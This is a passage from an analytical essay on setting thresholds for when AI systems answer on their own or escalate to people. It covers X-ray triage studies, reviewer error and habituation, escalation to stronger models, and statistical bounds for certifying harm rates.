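Two Danish studies show how the share of films cleared varies with the threshold and the patients. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested a tool on 1,529 hospital patients. The tool caught 99.1% of abnormal films and cleared 28% of the normal ones, or 7.8% of all films. Among outpatients, who are usually healthier, that share was 11.6%, according to Medical Xpress' *AI accurately identifies normal and abnormal chest X-rays* (2023).

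The second study, Plesner, Müller and colleagues' *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), tested one tool at three settings on films from 1,961 patients. Two radiologists had labelled 730 of these films unremarkable, meaning they showed nothing clinically significant. The study reports how many unremarkable films the tool cleared at each setting. The other figures in the table are calculated from its results, with misses rounded to whole films.

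| Share of remarkable films caught | Unremarkable films cleared | Remarkable films missed | Share of all films cleared | Extra films cleared per extra miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | 1 | 9% | 180 |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | 12 | 18% | 16 |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | 25 | 21% | 4 |

The last step, from 99% to 98%, clears only about 54 more films, and 13 of them show findings. Many missed findings are trivial, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of those patients would come to harm. But a hospital that chose the 98% setting because a 2% error rate sounds low would be making a very poor tradeoff on those extra films.

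The definition of harm also affects how many films a tool can clear. In the Dutch study, 81% of the films cleared at the conservative setting were entirely normal, but 95% had no clinically relevant findings. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) notes that radiologists have no standard definition of a normal film, and proposes that the profession or its regulators agree on one before hospitals use such tools.

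Clearing a case is harder when the system must rule out more types of finding. In *Doctor's Orders*, a study of adjusting commercial X-ray software to a hospital's needs, the software correctly ruled out a single type of finding in about 41% of cases on average. When it had to rule out all seven types at once, it correctly cleared only 13% of patients and missed a finding in another 7%. The two analyses used different cutoffs, so the broader task may not explain the whole drop.

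### How far a threshold carries over

Differences between patient groups explain most of the variation in the share of X-rays that AI tools clear. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies in which the reported share ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%. The lowest figure came from a study of British hospital patients (Dyer and colleagues, 2021), and the highest came from a study of the general population in India (Subramanian and colleagues, 2025). By the review's figures, both tools cleared at least 98% of the normal films, but about 85% of the British films were abnormal, compared with 0.3% of the Indian ones.

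The Indian tool missed a third of the abnormal films, while the British one missed 0.4%. The Indian tool cleared nearly all the films it read because so few of them were abnormal.

A threshold chosen for one group can therefore be wrong for another. In *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, a 2019 study, an AI system scored 2,652 breast X-ray exams from 1 to 10. If radiologists skipped exams that scored 2 or less, they would have 17% less work and miss 1% of the cancers. If they skipped exams that scored 5 or less, they would have 47% less work and miss 7%. Raising the threshold from 2 to 5 saves about 20 readings for each additional cancer missed.

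But a quarter of the exams in that study showed cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. If 60 in every 10,000 women had cancer and the system scored healthy and sick women as it did in the study, the same change in threshold would save about 1,000 readings for each additional cancer missed. The change could be unacceptable in the study's group and at least arguable in the screening group, even though the system and both thresholds are the same.

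Hospitals can also differ in ways that are hard to foresee. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* tested one method of skipping low-risk scans at three centres. The method allowed 20% less work at the first centre and 10% less at the second, but gave no significant benefit at the third.

The work saved may also be smaller than the share of cases cleared, because easy cases are quick to check. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, the AI tagged 56.7% of exams as normal. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on these exams and 67 seconds on the others, so the tagged exams took up only about 43% of their reading time. The tag may have made them read faster. Under the cost rule, a query that takes less time to review has a lower *c*, and therefore a lower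 threshold.

### A customer-service figure

Customer-service companies often publish high automation rates, but these are hard to compare with the X-ray results. Salesforce uses Agentforce, the AI agent it sells, on its own help site and claims it has handled more than five million conversations and resolved over 63% of them. In a 2026 product announcement, it claimed a rate of 70% across 4.3 million inquiries. Its executives had earlier given a figure of 84%, according to VentureBeat's *Salesforce used AI to cut support load by 5%*.

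These are all the company's own figures. CX Today's *Why Salesforce Agentforce Contact Center Just Changed the Automation Scorecard* notes that the 70% has no stated time period or independent audit, and advises buyers to ask how often customers come back with the same problem. The 84% also came with a fall of only 5% in support cases. This may be because most of the resolved conversations would never have reached staff anyway.

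The agent's autonomy rate is probably higher than its 63% resolution rate, because it also sends replies without review in the conversations it fails to resolve. Salesforce gives no harm rate alongside these figures, so outsiders can't tell whether its threshold is too high or too low.

The pricing does add a term to the cost rule. Salesforce charges $2 when the agent resolves an issue and nothing if the customer asks for a person. If an autonomous answer costs *a*, the system should answer when *p* < (*c* − *a*)/*H*. If an escalation costs $5 and a harmful answer costs $500, the $2 charge lowers the threshold from 1% to 0.6%. The charge wouldn't change the best autonomy rate at any of the five costs of harm in the first table.

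### Pricing harm or capping it

The cost rule requires a price for harm, which is the part people are most likely to object to. The price of a poor film recommendation is easy to guess, but reasonable estimates for a missed tumour could differ by a factor of a hundred. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list their assumption of known, fixed costs as a limitation. The operator saves the $5, while the patient or customer suffers most of the harm, so an operator that counts only its own refunds and legal bills will underestimate that price and set the threshold too high.

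The alternative is to fix a limit on harm and automate as much as possible within it. Ye and colleagues think clinical systems should act only when they can meet a target risk and otherwise defer. Nash and colleagues propose that an autonomous X-ray tool should at least meet the standards set for human reporters. A limit is easier to explain to the public than a dollar value for an injury, and an auditor can check it against a sample of answers.

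The limit must account for the severity of errors as well as their number. When Plesner and colleagues set their 2024 tool to miss as many remarkable films as the original radiology reports, each missed 158, but 27 of the tool's misses were critical, compared with 14 of the reports'. Plesner told RSNA, in *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), that radiologists probably did better because they interpret a film in light of the patient's situation. The reports caught 87.2% of remarkable films, but the tool had to catch at least 95.4% to have no more critical misses than they did.

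Setting a limit on harmful answers still implies a price for each one, whether or not anyone would defend it. The cap of ten a month led the invented service to 75% autonomy, which is the cheapest choice only if a harmful answer costs between $250 and about $1,670. If the true cost is $5,000, the service should answer only 55% of queries on its own. Maximising autonomy under a limit uses as much of the allowance as possible, even when the last queries aren't worth the risk.

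A limit on the average harm rate can also let a service answer more dangerous queries just because it receives more safe ones. Suppose at most 1% of the service's autonomous replies may be harmful. At full autonomy the rate is 1.376%, so the service has to escalate band E. Then 10,000 extra band A queries arrive each month. The average at full autonomy falls to 0.69%, so the service may now answer band E as well, which adds 100 harmful answers a month even though band E is exactly as dangerous as before. The *c*/*H* rule would still escalate band E at any price of harm above $50, because it is applied to each query separately.

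A cap on the number of harmful answers doesn't have this flaw, but it gets stricter as a service grows. If the invented service doubled in size with the same mix of queries, a cap of ten a month would lower its autonomy rate from 75% to 55%, even though no query had become riskier.

Using both methods and taking the lower autonomy rate is probably the most defensible approach. The operator calculates the rate for a range of plausible prices, including harm to other people, and treats the limit as a ceiling. In some places the law sets the ceiling. Nash and colleagues report that UK regulations require a human to sign off every X-ray report, so the lawful autonomy rate for those reports is zero whatever the costs.

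### 99% on a fifth of the work, or 80% on most of it

The cost rule can also test Ye and colleagues' preference for 99% accuracy on 20% of a task over 80% accuracy on 80% of it. If *H* is now the average cost of an error, the errors and escalations over 10,000 cases cost 20*H* + 8,000*c* for the narrow system and 1,600*H* + 2,000*c* for the broad one. The narrow system is cheaper when 1,580*H* > 6,000*c*, or when an error costs more than about 3.8 times as much as an escalation, which is about $19 if an escalation costs $5.

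Clinical errors usually cost more than that, which supports the preference in medicine. But by the same arithmetic, the narrow system may also be too permissive. Escalating everything costs 10,000*c*, which is less than the narrow system costs if an error costs more than 100 escalations, or $500. Many clinical errors do, and for those, 99% accuracy isn't good enough. The system should then answer a smaller, safer share of cases, or none.

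Ye and colleagues also argue that the broad system doesn't show which of its answers are wrong. The narrow one doesn't either, but only 1 in 100 of its answers is wrong, compared with 1 in 5 for the broad system. The comparison also leaves out how well each system's score ranks its answers. If the broad system's score ranks them well, its operator may be able to lower the threshold until the system also reaches 99% accuracy on 20% of cases. The two could be the same system at different thresholds.

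### Why "automate 80%" has no general basis

A target such as "automate 80% of queries" sets the autonomy rate before anyone has looked at the costs, the queries or the score. Suppose two operators adopt this target, one with the easier mix above and one with the harder mix, and each harmful answer costs $500. The first operator escalates 1,500 queries a month that it should have answered, which raises its expected monthly cost from $4,925 to $10,800. The second has to answer all of band D and half of band E to reach the target, so it sends about 265 harmful answers a month instead of five, and its expected monthly cost rises from about $37,500 to $142,500.

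Targets taken from published results have the same problem. Vasilev and colleagues suggest 54.8% as a natural benchmark for chest X-rays, based on the share cleared in a large Moscow screening study that also had Vasilev as lead author. About 55% of the films in that study were normal, and the tool cleared essentially all of the normal ones, so the benchmark mostly reflects how healthy the people screened were.

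Their average of 42.3% across studies is no better as a target. They call it weighted, but it matches the simple mean of the 12 results they list. Two of those results, the 53% from Schalekamp and colleagues and the 28% from Plesner and colleagues' 2023 study, are shares of normal films, not of all films. Weighting the listed results by the number of films in each study gives about 77%, because three very large screening programmes contributed 98% of the films.

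## What happens to the queries that are escalated

The people who handle escalated queries can make mistakes, and they may take hours or days to answer. The cost rule, under which the system answers when a query's risk is below *c*/*H*, does not yet account for either problem. Including them makes escalation less attractive and so raises the threshold.

### When the person can be wrong

Let *h* be the probability that a person's answer to an escalated query is harmful. The expected loss from escalating is now *c* + *hH*, while the expected loss from answering is still *pH*. The system should answer when *p* < *c*/*H* + *h*.

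If reviewers are perfect and a harmful answer costs $100,000, the invented service should escalate every query, because the threshold, *c*/*H*, is 0.005%. If 0.2% of the reviewers' answers are harmful, the threshold rises to 0.205%. The risk in bands A and B is below that, so the best autonomy rate rises from 0 to 55%.

| Bands the system answers | Autonomy rate | Harmful answers a month from the system | Harmful answers a month from people | Total |
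|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| A | 30% | 0.3 | 14 | 14.3 |
| A to B | 55% | 1.55 | 9 | 10.55 |
| A to C | 75% | 7.55 | 5 | 12.55 |
| A to D | 90% | 37.55 | 2 | 39.55 |
| A to E | 100% | 137.55 | 0 | 137.55 |

Escalating every query causes almost twice as much harm as letting the system answer 55% of queries on its own. That rate remains the best at any price of harm, *H*, above $5,000, because *c*/*H* becomes so small that the rule just compares the system's chance of doing harm with the person's.

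The table assumes that people are equally error-prone in every band, which is unlikely. Suppose 0.2% of reviewers' answers are harmful overall, but they make most of their mistakes on hard questions, and only 0.04% of their band B answers are harmful. The threshold for band B is then 0.045%, just below the system's harm rate of 0.05%, so the service should escalate band B after all. An operator therefore needs to know *h* for the queries near the threshold. It can have experts grade a sample of staff replies to those queries, using the same definition of harm as for the system's answers and without knowing whether staff or the system wrote each answer.

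### Harm from waiting

The cost *c* already includes the inconvenience of waiting, but a late answer can also harm someone. If *w* is the probability that the delay does as much harm as a harmful answer, the system should answer when *p* < *c*/*H* + *h* + *w*.

To estimate *w*, an operator can ask experts how long each query in a sample of escalated queries could safely wait, then compare those limits with the actual reply times. It can then estimate how often a late reply leads to harm by following up with users where possible.

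Suppose 2% of band C queries need a reply within four hours, a quarter of those wait longer, and one in ten of the late replies leads to harm. Multiplying the three gives a *w* of 0.05%. With *H* at $100,000 and *h* at 0.2%, the threshold is 0.255%. Band C's risk of 0.3% is above that, so the service still escalates it. If the queue grows until every urgent query is late, *w* rises to 0.2% and the threshold to 0.405%. The service should then answer band C itself, unless it can shorten the queue.

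The last of the three estimates is the least reliable, because operators rarely learn what happened to a user who waited too long. A range reflects this uncertainty better than a single figure. Urgent topics also need their own *w*, because an average over all queries would hide them.

### Reviewer capacity

A team of reviewers can handle only a limited number of queries. Suppose *H* is $500 and reviewers make no mistakes. The invented service should then escalate the 2,500 queries in bands D and E. If its staff can review only 1,500 a month, the answers to 1,000 band D queries have to go out unreviewed.

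One more review would avoid an expected loss of $10 (2% of $500) and cost $5 in labour, for a net gain of $5. Economists call this gain the shadow price of capacity. Adding it to the ordinary $5 cost of an escalation gives a threshold of $10/$500, or 2%, which is the threshold the shortage has already forced on the service. The operator should therefore be willing to pay up to $5 extra per review for overtime.

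The shadow price changes as the queue grows and shrinks. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models this mathematically. The model's state consists of the backlog *n*, which is the number of tasks waiting or under review, and the reliability regime *r*, which indicates whether the AI is working normally or has become less accurate. The control variable is the risk threshold, which the controller can change whenever a task arrives.

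Let *V*(*n*, *r*) be the lowest expected future cost from a given state. Escalating a task costs the review fee and adds one task to the backlog. The best policy escalates when

expected loss from automating ≥ review fee + *V*(*n* + 1, *r*) − *V*(*n*, *r*).

The difference between the two *V* terms is the shadow price. It is low when reviewers are idle, because one more task delays almost nobody. As the backlog grows, each added task worsens an already serious delay, so the shadow price rises. The threshold rises with it, and only riskier tasks are worth escalating.

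A drop in the AI's reliability has two opposing effects on the threshold. Each automated task becomes riskier, which favours a lower threshold. But the controller also expects more escalations soon, which makes reviewers' time more valuable and favours a higher one. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls, but only by assuming that the first effect is at least as large as the second.

Wang and Rachev tested this model in a simulation of content moderation, not in the field. The adaptive policy cost 55% less than a fixed threshold, but the fixed threshold was a weak baseline. It left the five simulated reviewers almost idle, with an average of only 0.22 tasks waiting or under review, and a lower fixed threshold would probably have done far better. A policy that adapted to the backlog but ignored reliability cost only about 4% more than the full adaptive policy, though it made nearly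 twice as many severe errors (4.65% against 2.54%). The model also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, however long the queue.

### Should a busy queue make a risky answer acceptable?

A dangerous answer harms a patient just as much when the pharmacists are busy. If waiting would only annoy her, raising the escalation threshold as the backlog grows puts her safety at risk for other people's convenience. The argument for raising it is much stronger when waiting is itself dangerous, because then the patient faces a risk either way.

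Wang and Rachev's model allows for a safety cap, a limit that the threshold may not exceed however large the backlog gets. But they prove that if tasks above the cap arrive faster than staff can review them, any policy that respects the cap lets the queue grow without limit. Suppose the invented service never lets the system answer a query with a risk above 1%, and so has to escalate 2,500 queries a month. If staff can review only 2,000, the backlog grows by 500 every month, and the operator must hire more people or accept fewer queries.

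Fixed rules for protected topics, such as overdoses, can stay in force while the threshold moves for routine queries, and the operator can put the queries these rules escalate at the front of the queue. For other queries, a holding message can make the wait safer. Experts write it in advance, and it tells the user when to expect a reply and where to get help sooner. If no person ever replies, the user has in effect received a refusal.

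That can happen even when there seem to be enough staff. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) studied a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in Rajasthan, India. When the chatbot couldn't answer a question from its medical documents, it forwarded the question to the nurse-midwives who supervise these workers and replied only after at least three of them agreed. Twenty health workers and 15 supervisors took part over 107 days.

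The chatbot forwarded 264 questions, about two and a half a day. It asked several supervisors about each question, so it sent them 6,915 prompts, about 26 per question. The supervisors accepted 1,491 of these prompts. Only 19 questions got an agreed answer, after an average of 58.6 hours, and by then the health workers had usually found an answer elsewhere.

In interviews, some supervisors told Ramjee and colleagues they felt overwhelmed and many questions were too basic. They had no incentive to reply, and some feared being judged for answering wrongly or admitting they didn't know. Ramjee and colleagues suggest limiting how many questions each expert receives per day and letting users rephrase a question before the chatbot forwards it, since some questions reached supervisors only because the software had transcribed a voice message incorrectly. Requiring an answer from only one supervisor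 would have reduced the workload further, but the answer would have been less reliable, so *h* might have risen.

### Approval by habit

A reviewer who has approved many good drafts may start approving them without reading them carefully. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this among 400 programmers who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each programmer's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months.

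Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they didn't measure whether the code got better. Better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, so the drop in comments doesn't show that habit is the cause.

Studies with planted errors give more direct evidence, because the researchers know which drafts are wrong. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, from PCMedProject, describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to Epocrates, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that they caught about a quarter to a third of the mistakes, for errors and omissions alike. So in many other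 cases, they edited the draft but left the mistake in.

When people check drafts, *h* depends on *p*. If a reviewer catches a fraction *k* of harmful drafts and adds no new errors, *h* is (1 − *k*)*p*, and the system should answer when *p* < *c*/(*kH*). With *H* at $500, lowering *k* from 1 to one third raises the threshold from 1% to 3% and the best autonomy rate from 75% to 90%. Even at this best setting, the service expects about 104 harmful answers a month, compared with 7.55 when reviewers catch everything. It also costs about $57,000 a month instead of $16,275, so improving the review would be worth far more than moving the threshold.

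Some reviewers are more selective. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the AI drafts they received. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft in those that clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded. Missed escalations of care were 1.1 percentage points more common in the drafts they used. This could mean that clinicians catch obvious errors and miss subtle ones, but they used only 132 drafts, so the difference comes to one or two messages.

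An operator can measure *k* on its own staff by adding drafts with known errors to the queue and removing them before they reach users. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also proposes watching for reviews that get quicker while the approval rate stays the same, and moving people between tasks. To tell whether reviews are getting quicker, the operator has to time only the reading, because the time from submission to review includes waiting. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the code sat in a queue for longer.

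### Escalating to a stronger model

A system can also pass a difficult query to a more capable, more expensive model. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives that the smaller model should hand over a finished answer when its chance of being right is below *q* − *γ*/*L*, where *q* is the stronger model's chance of being right, *γ* is the cost of handing over, and *L* is the loss from an error. With *h* = 1 − *q*, *c* = *γ* and *H* = *L*, this is the same rule as for a fallible person, which is to escalate when *p* is above *c*/*H* + *h*.

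Shaikh tried the idea on 257 programming tasks with two small open models from the same family. The weaker model solved 62.3% and the stronger one 80.9%. But the stronger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the weaker one failed, so its failure rate on those tasks was 44%, compared with 19% overall. An operator who used 19% as *h* for those tasks would greatly overestimate the value of escalating them. People probably also do worse on queries that are hard for AI systems, though they may not fail on the same ones.

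A stronger model replies in seconds and doesn't get tired, but it can still be too trusting. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a reviewer of AI drafts with planted defects. The model caught 32% of the defects when it could look up one source and all of them when it could look up nine. When the experimenters told it that 3% of drafts were defective, though the true figure was 30%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft.

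An answer from a stronger model still counts as autonomous, because no person has reviewed it. Queries of moderate risk can sensibly go to the stronger model first, and then to a person if its answer also scores too high for risk. Queries on protected topics should go straight to a person.

### Checking only part of a case

A person does not have to check every part of an escalated case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose the parts that most need checking. They divided the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects and had a language model assess each one. A selection rule then picked a few aspects for human assessment, and a statistical model combined the human and AI assessments to predict the paper's final review score. On about 3,400 conference papers, this method performed about as well as full human review while using 20% to 30%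 of the human input.

In their linear model, the value of checking an aspect depends on how much it matters to the final decision and how uncertain it remains after the AI's assessment. If the remaining uncertainties are independent, the value is the aspect's squared weight multiplied by its remaining variance. Checking an aspect with weight 3 and variance 1 is worth 9, while checking one with weight 1 and variance 4 is worth 4, so a person should check the first aspect before the second. For the customer who asked about ibuprofen, the pharmacist should probably check the interaction with her blood-pressure tablets and skip the tone of the reply.

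However, the method can predict review scores well and still not prevent harm. It penalises overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, but calling a dangerous drug combination safe is much worse than calling a safe one dangerous. A checklist can also miss omissions, so one item should always be whether the draft leaves out anything vital.

Partial checking lowers *c* but may raise *h*. Cutting the cost of an escalation from $5 to $1.50 is worthwhile only if the increase in *h* costs less than $3.50 per query. With *H* at $500, *h* can rise by up to 0.7 percentage points. With *H* at $100,000, it can rise by only 0.0035 points, so a full check is almost certainly better.

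## Bounding the harm rate from a reviewed sample

So far, the operator of the invented service has known the exact harm rate in each band. A real operator has to estimate it from a calibration set, a random sample of queries whose answers experts have labelled harmful or harmless. The operator can then issue a risk certificate, a statement that, at a given confidence level, the true harm rate at a threshold is below some limit.

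### Why an observed rate is no guarantee

Suppose experts check 600 of the system's answers and find no harmful ones. The true harm rate may still be above zero. If 0.1% of answers were harmful, a random sample of 600 would contain none 55% of the time. Even at a true rate of 0.5%, it would contain none about 5% of the time.

Observed rates mislead even more when the operator uses them to pick the threshold, because the threshold that looks best is often one where the sample happened to contain unusually few errors. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, tested two small open models on questions about a passage and on medical multiple-choice questions. For each of 100 random splits of the data, they chose the loosest threshold at which no more than 15% of the calibration answers were wrong, then measured the error rate on other questions. That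 rate was above 15% in 61% to 72% of the splits, depending on the model and the task.

Some of those breaches come from chance in which questions landed in the test set, since a threshold with a true error rate of exactly 15% would have a measured rate above 15% in about half of the splits. But the average error rate was also above 15%, at 16.1% to 17.0%.

### The exact bound

Clopper and Pearson published the standard bound for this problem in 1934. Suppose *k* of *n* labelled answers are harmful. The upper bound *U* is the harm rate at which a sample with *k* or fewer harmful answers would turn up with probability *δ*:

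P(Binomial(*n*, *U*) ≤ *k*) = *δ*.

Here *δ* is the error allowance, the highest acceptable chance that the true rate lies above the bound. For 95% confidence, *δ* is 5%. A spreadsheet can calculate *U* as the 1 − *δ* quantile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*.

If the sample contains no harmful answers, the equation becomes (1 − *U*)^*n* = *δ*, so *U* is approximately −ln(*δ*)/*n*. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*. The true rate could therefore be as high as about 3% if there are no harmful answers in a sample of 100, or about 0.3% if there are none in 1,000. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

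Each harmful answer in the sample raises the bound. For 1,500 answers, the 95% bound is 0.20% with no harmful answers, 0.32% with one, 0.42% with two and 0.52% with three. An operator with a limit of 0.5% can therefore accept at most two harmful answers in a sample of that size.

The usual normal approximation is simpler than an exact bound, but it can be badly wrong when harm is rare. It adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate. For 2 harmful answers in 1,500, it gives a bound of 0.29% instead of the exact 0.42%, and for none in 600 it gives zero. The approximation becomes reliable only as the sample grows, so *SIFT* (2026), a method for checking models' written reasoning, treats only an exact bound or another valid binomial bound as a finite-sample guarantee.

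The 95% means that if an operator drew many samples from the same service and calculated a bound from each, at least 95% of the bounds would be above the true harm rate. It is not the probability that a particular threshold is safe, which would also depend on what the operator knew about the system beforehand.

### Five thresholds and one sample

Suppose the operator of the invented service labels 2,000 random queries and wants at most 0.5% of the system's autonomous answers to be harmful. The system drafts an answer to every query, including those it would normally escalate, so the operator can use the same labels to test all five thresholds.

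| Bands answered | Autonomy rate | Harmful answers found | Observed harm rate | 95% bound | 99% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0 of 600 | 0% | 0.498% | 0.765% |
| A to B | 55% | 0 of 1,100 | 0% | 0.272% | 0.418% |
| A to C | 75% | 2 of 1,500 | 0.133% | 0.419% | 0.559% |
| A to D | 90% | 8 of 1,800 | 0.444% | 0.80% | 0.96% |
| A to E | 100% | 28 of 2,000 | 1.4% | 1.91% | 2.14% |

An operator who relied on observed harm rates would choose 90% autonomy. That choice would meet the limit, because the true harm rate there is 0.417%, but a sample of 1,800 answers is too small to confirm it.

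Each of the five 95% bounds in the table has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 25%. An operator who always picks the loosest threshold that passes may well pick one whose bound is too low.

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed 5% chance of error by the number of thresholds. With five thresholds, each gets 1%, so the service has to use the 99% bounds. The chance that any of the five bounds is too low is then at most 5%. Only the threshold for 55% autonomy passes when the service uses these bounds.

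Neither sample contained a harmful answer, but 55% passes and 30% fails because the first sample has 1,100 answers and the second only 600. At 99% confidence, a sample with no harmful answers must contain at least 919 answers to show that the harm rate is below 0.5%. The failure at 30% therefore doesn't mean that those answers are more dangerous.

An operator can calculate this minimum before paying for any labels. With *M* thresholds and a limit *α*, the strictest sample must contain at least ln(*δ*/*M*)/ln(1 − *α*) answers. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), on when language models should decline reasoning problems, uses ten thresholds and sets *δ* to 10%. With these settings, certifying an error rate of at most 10% takes at least 44 accepted answers, and certifying at most 30% takes 13. The minimum grows quickly as *α* approaches zero.

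### Testing in a fixed order

The service can avoid dividing its allowance if it tests the thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) recommends this when the operator knows in advance which settings are most likely to be safe, which here are the strictest thresholds.

The service starts at 30% autonomy and uses the full 5% allowance for each test. The 95% bound is 0.498%, which only just passes. The bounds at 55% and 75% autonomy are 0.272% and 0.419%, which also pass. At 90% autonomy the bound is 0.80%, which fails, so the service stops testing and certifies 75%.

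The result at 75% depends on the correction. If the true harm rate were 0.5%, the probability of finding two or fewer harmful answers in a sample of 1,500 would be about 2%. That probability is below the 5% allowed for a test in a fixed order, but above the 1% allowed under Bonferroni.

Testing the thresholds in a fixed order needs no correction for multiple tests. A threshold is unsafe if its true harm rate is above the limit. Testing stops at the first failure, so the service can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. This argument fails if the operator looks at the labels before choosing the order, because the operator could then start with thresholds that happened to look safe in the sample.

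Fixed-order testing certifies no threshold if the first one fails. One harmful answer among the first 600 would cause this by raising the bound at 30% autonomy to 0.79%. With band A's true harm rate, this would happen in about 6% of samples. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of when medical language models should abstain, rejects fixed-order testing for this reason and uses a Bonferroni correction over 20 thresholds instead.

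Starting at 55% would be a better remedy for the invented service. The service needs 598 labelled answers to pass at 95% confidence even if none are harmful, so the operator could have known in advance that it would fail with one harmful answer among 600. At 55% autonomy, it can pass with one harmful answer among 1,100. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points, as long as the operator divides the allowance between them.

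The result depends partly on which queries happen to be sampled. Given the true harm rates, and starting at 30%, about 77% of samples of 2,000 queries would certify at least 75% autonomy. About 15% would certify only 55%, and most of the rest would certify nothing.

A certificate also shows only that harm is below the limit. At 75% autonomy, a bound of 0.419% is compatible with up to 31 harmful answers a month, about four times the true average of 7.55. The certified 75% is therefore a maximum, and the cost rule may still give a lower rate.

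### Two kinds of guarantee

Learn then Test is the general method behind both procedures above. For each setting, it starts from the hypothesis that the true risk is above the limit and certifies the setting if the labelled sample gives strong enough evidence against this. Its guarantee is

P(true risk at the chosen setting ≤ *α*) ≥ 1 − *δ*.

The guarantee holds simultaneously for every setting that passes, so the operator can choose between them afterwards, for example by cost. It doesn't depend on how the model works or how good its risk score is, though few thresholds will pass if the score is useless. It mainly assumes that the labelled queries and the future ones are independent draws from the same distribution.

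Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the expected loss on the next case is at most *α*, averaged over that case and the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. An operator with an unlucky calibration set can therefore have a true harm rate above *α* for as long as it keeps the threshold. The guarantee requires only that the cases be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

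For a count of harmful answers, the rule is very simple. The operator takes the loosest threshold at which

(harmful answers + 1)/(labelled queries + 1) ≤ *α*.

The added 1 counts the next query as if the system will answer it harmfully. The denominator includes escalated queries, so this rule limits harm per query received. With a limit of 0.5%, the invented service could choose 90% autonomy, because (8 + 1)/(2,000 + 1) is 0.45%. Learn then Test would again stop at 75%, because the 95% upper bound for 8 harmful answers in 2,000 queries is 0.72%. The average guarantee allows 15 more percentage points of autonomy, but an operator has only one calibration set, and users bear the risk if that set happens to understate the harm rate.

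Conformal risk control doesn't directly cover harm per autonomous answer, because it requires each query's loss to move in only one direction as the threshold changes. Harm per query received meets this condition, since answering one more query can only raise it or leave it unchanged. But harm per autonomous answer can move either way, falling if the extra answer is harmless and rising if it is harmful. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that without this condition the method can exceed its limit by almost as much as the loss allows.

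*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes two repairs. The first replaces each answer's loss with its highest value at any stricter threshold, which keeps the guarantee but makes the system very cautious. When Lin and Dong tried it with a 15% error limit, their system answered only 12.8% of the passage questions and 18.9% of the medical ones. The second repair applies the same idea to the average loss over the whole sample. It is less cautious, but the guarantee for Lin and Dong's version holds only in the limit of an infinitely large calibration set.

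*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, meaning how little the chosen threshold changes when one labelled case is removed. If the change is small, the guarantee holds approximately, even for losses that can rise or fall as the threshold increases.

### Three newer methods

Three recent methods try to let the system answer more queries on its own while keeping its error rate below a limit. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applies the Clopper-Pearson bound to language models. It accepts the loosest threshold at which the bound is below the limit, provided the bound is also below the limit at every stricter threshold. *COIN* argues that this rule needs no Bonferroni correction. That is right if the operator tests thresholds from strictest to loosest and stops at the first failure, which is fixed-order testing. But the paper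 also describes taking the loosest threshold that passes, even if a stricter one fails, and that version would need a correction.

The rule also has to start at a threshold that accepts enough answers. If the strictest threshold accepts only one answer, and that answer is correct, the 95% bound on its error rate is still 95%, so the test stops immediately. With a 15% error limit, the first threshold has to accept at least 19 answers, even if all of them are correct.

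On common-sense questions with a 15% limit on the error rate, COIN accepted 85% of one model's correct answers, compared with 49% for an earlier conformal method. This share was counted as zero for any run whose error rate on the test questions exceeded the limit. That probably explains why COIN seemed to accept more correct answers with a looser bound, Hoeffding's, than with Clopper-Pearson (92% against 79% for another model). A looser bound can never lead to a threshold that accepts more answers, so a gap that large implies that the Clopper-Pearson version exceeded the limit on the test questions in at least about 13 of 100 runs. Many of these breaches may be due to chance variation in the test questions.

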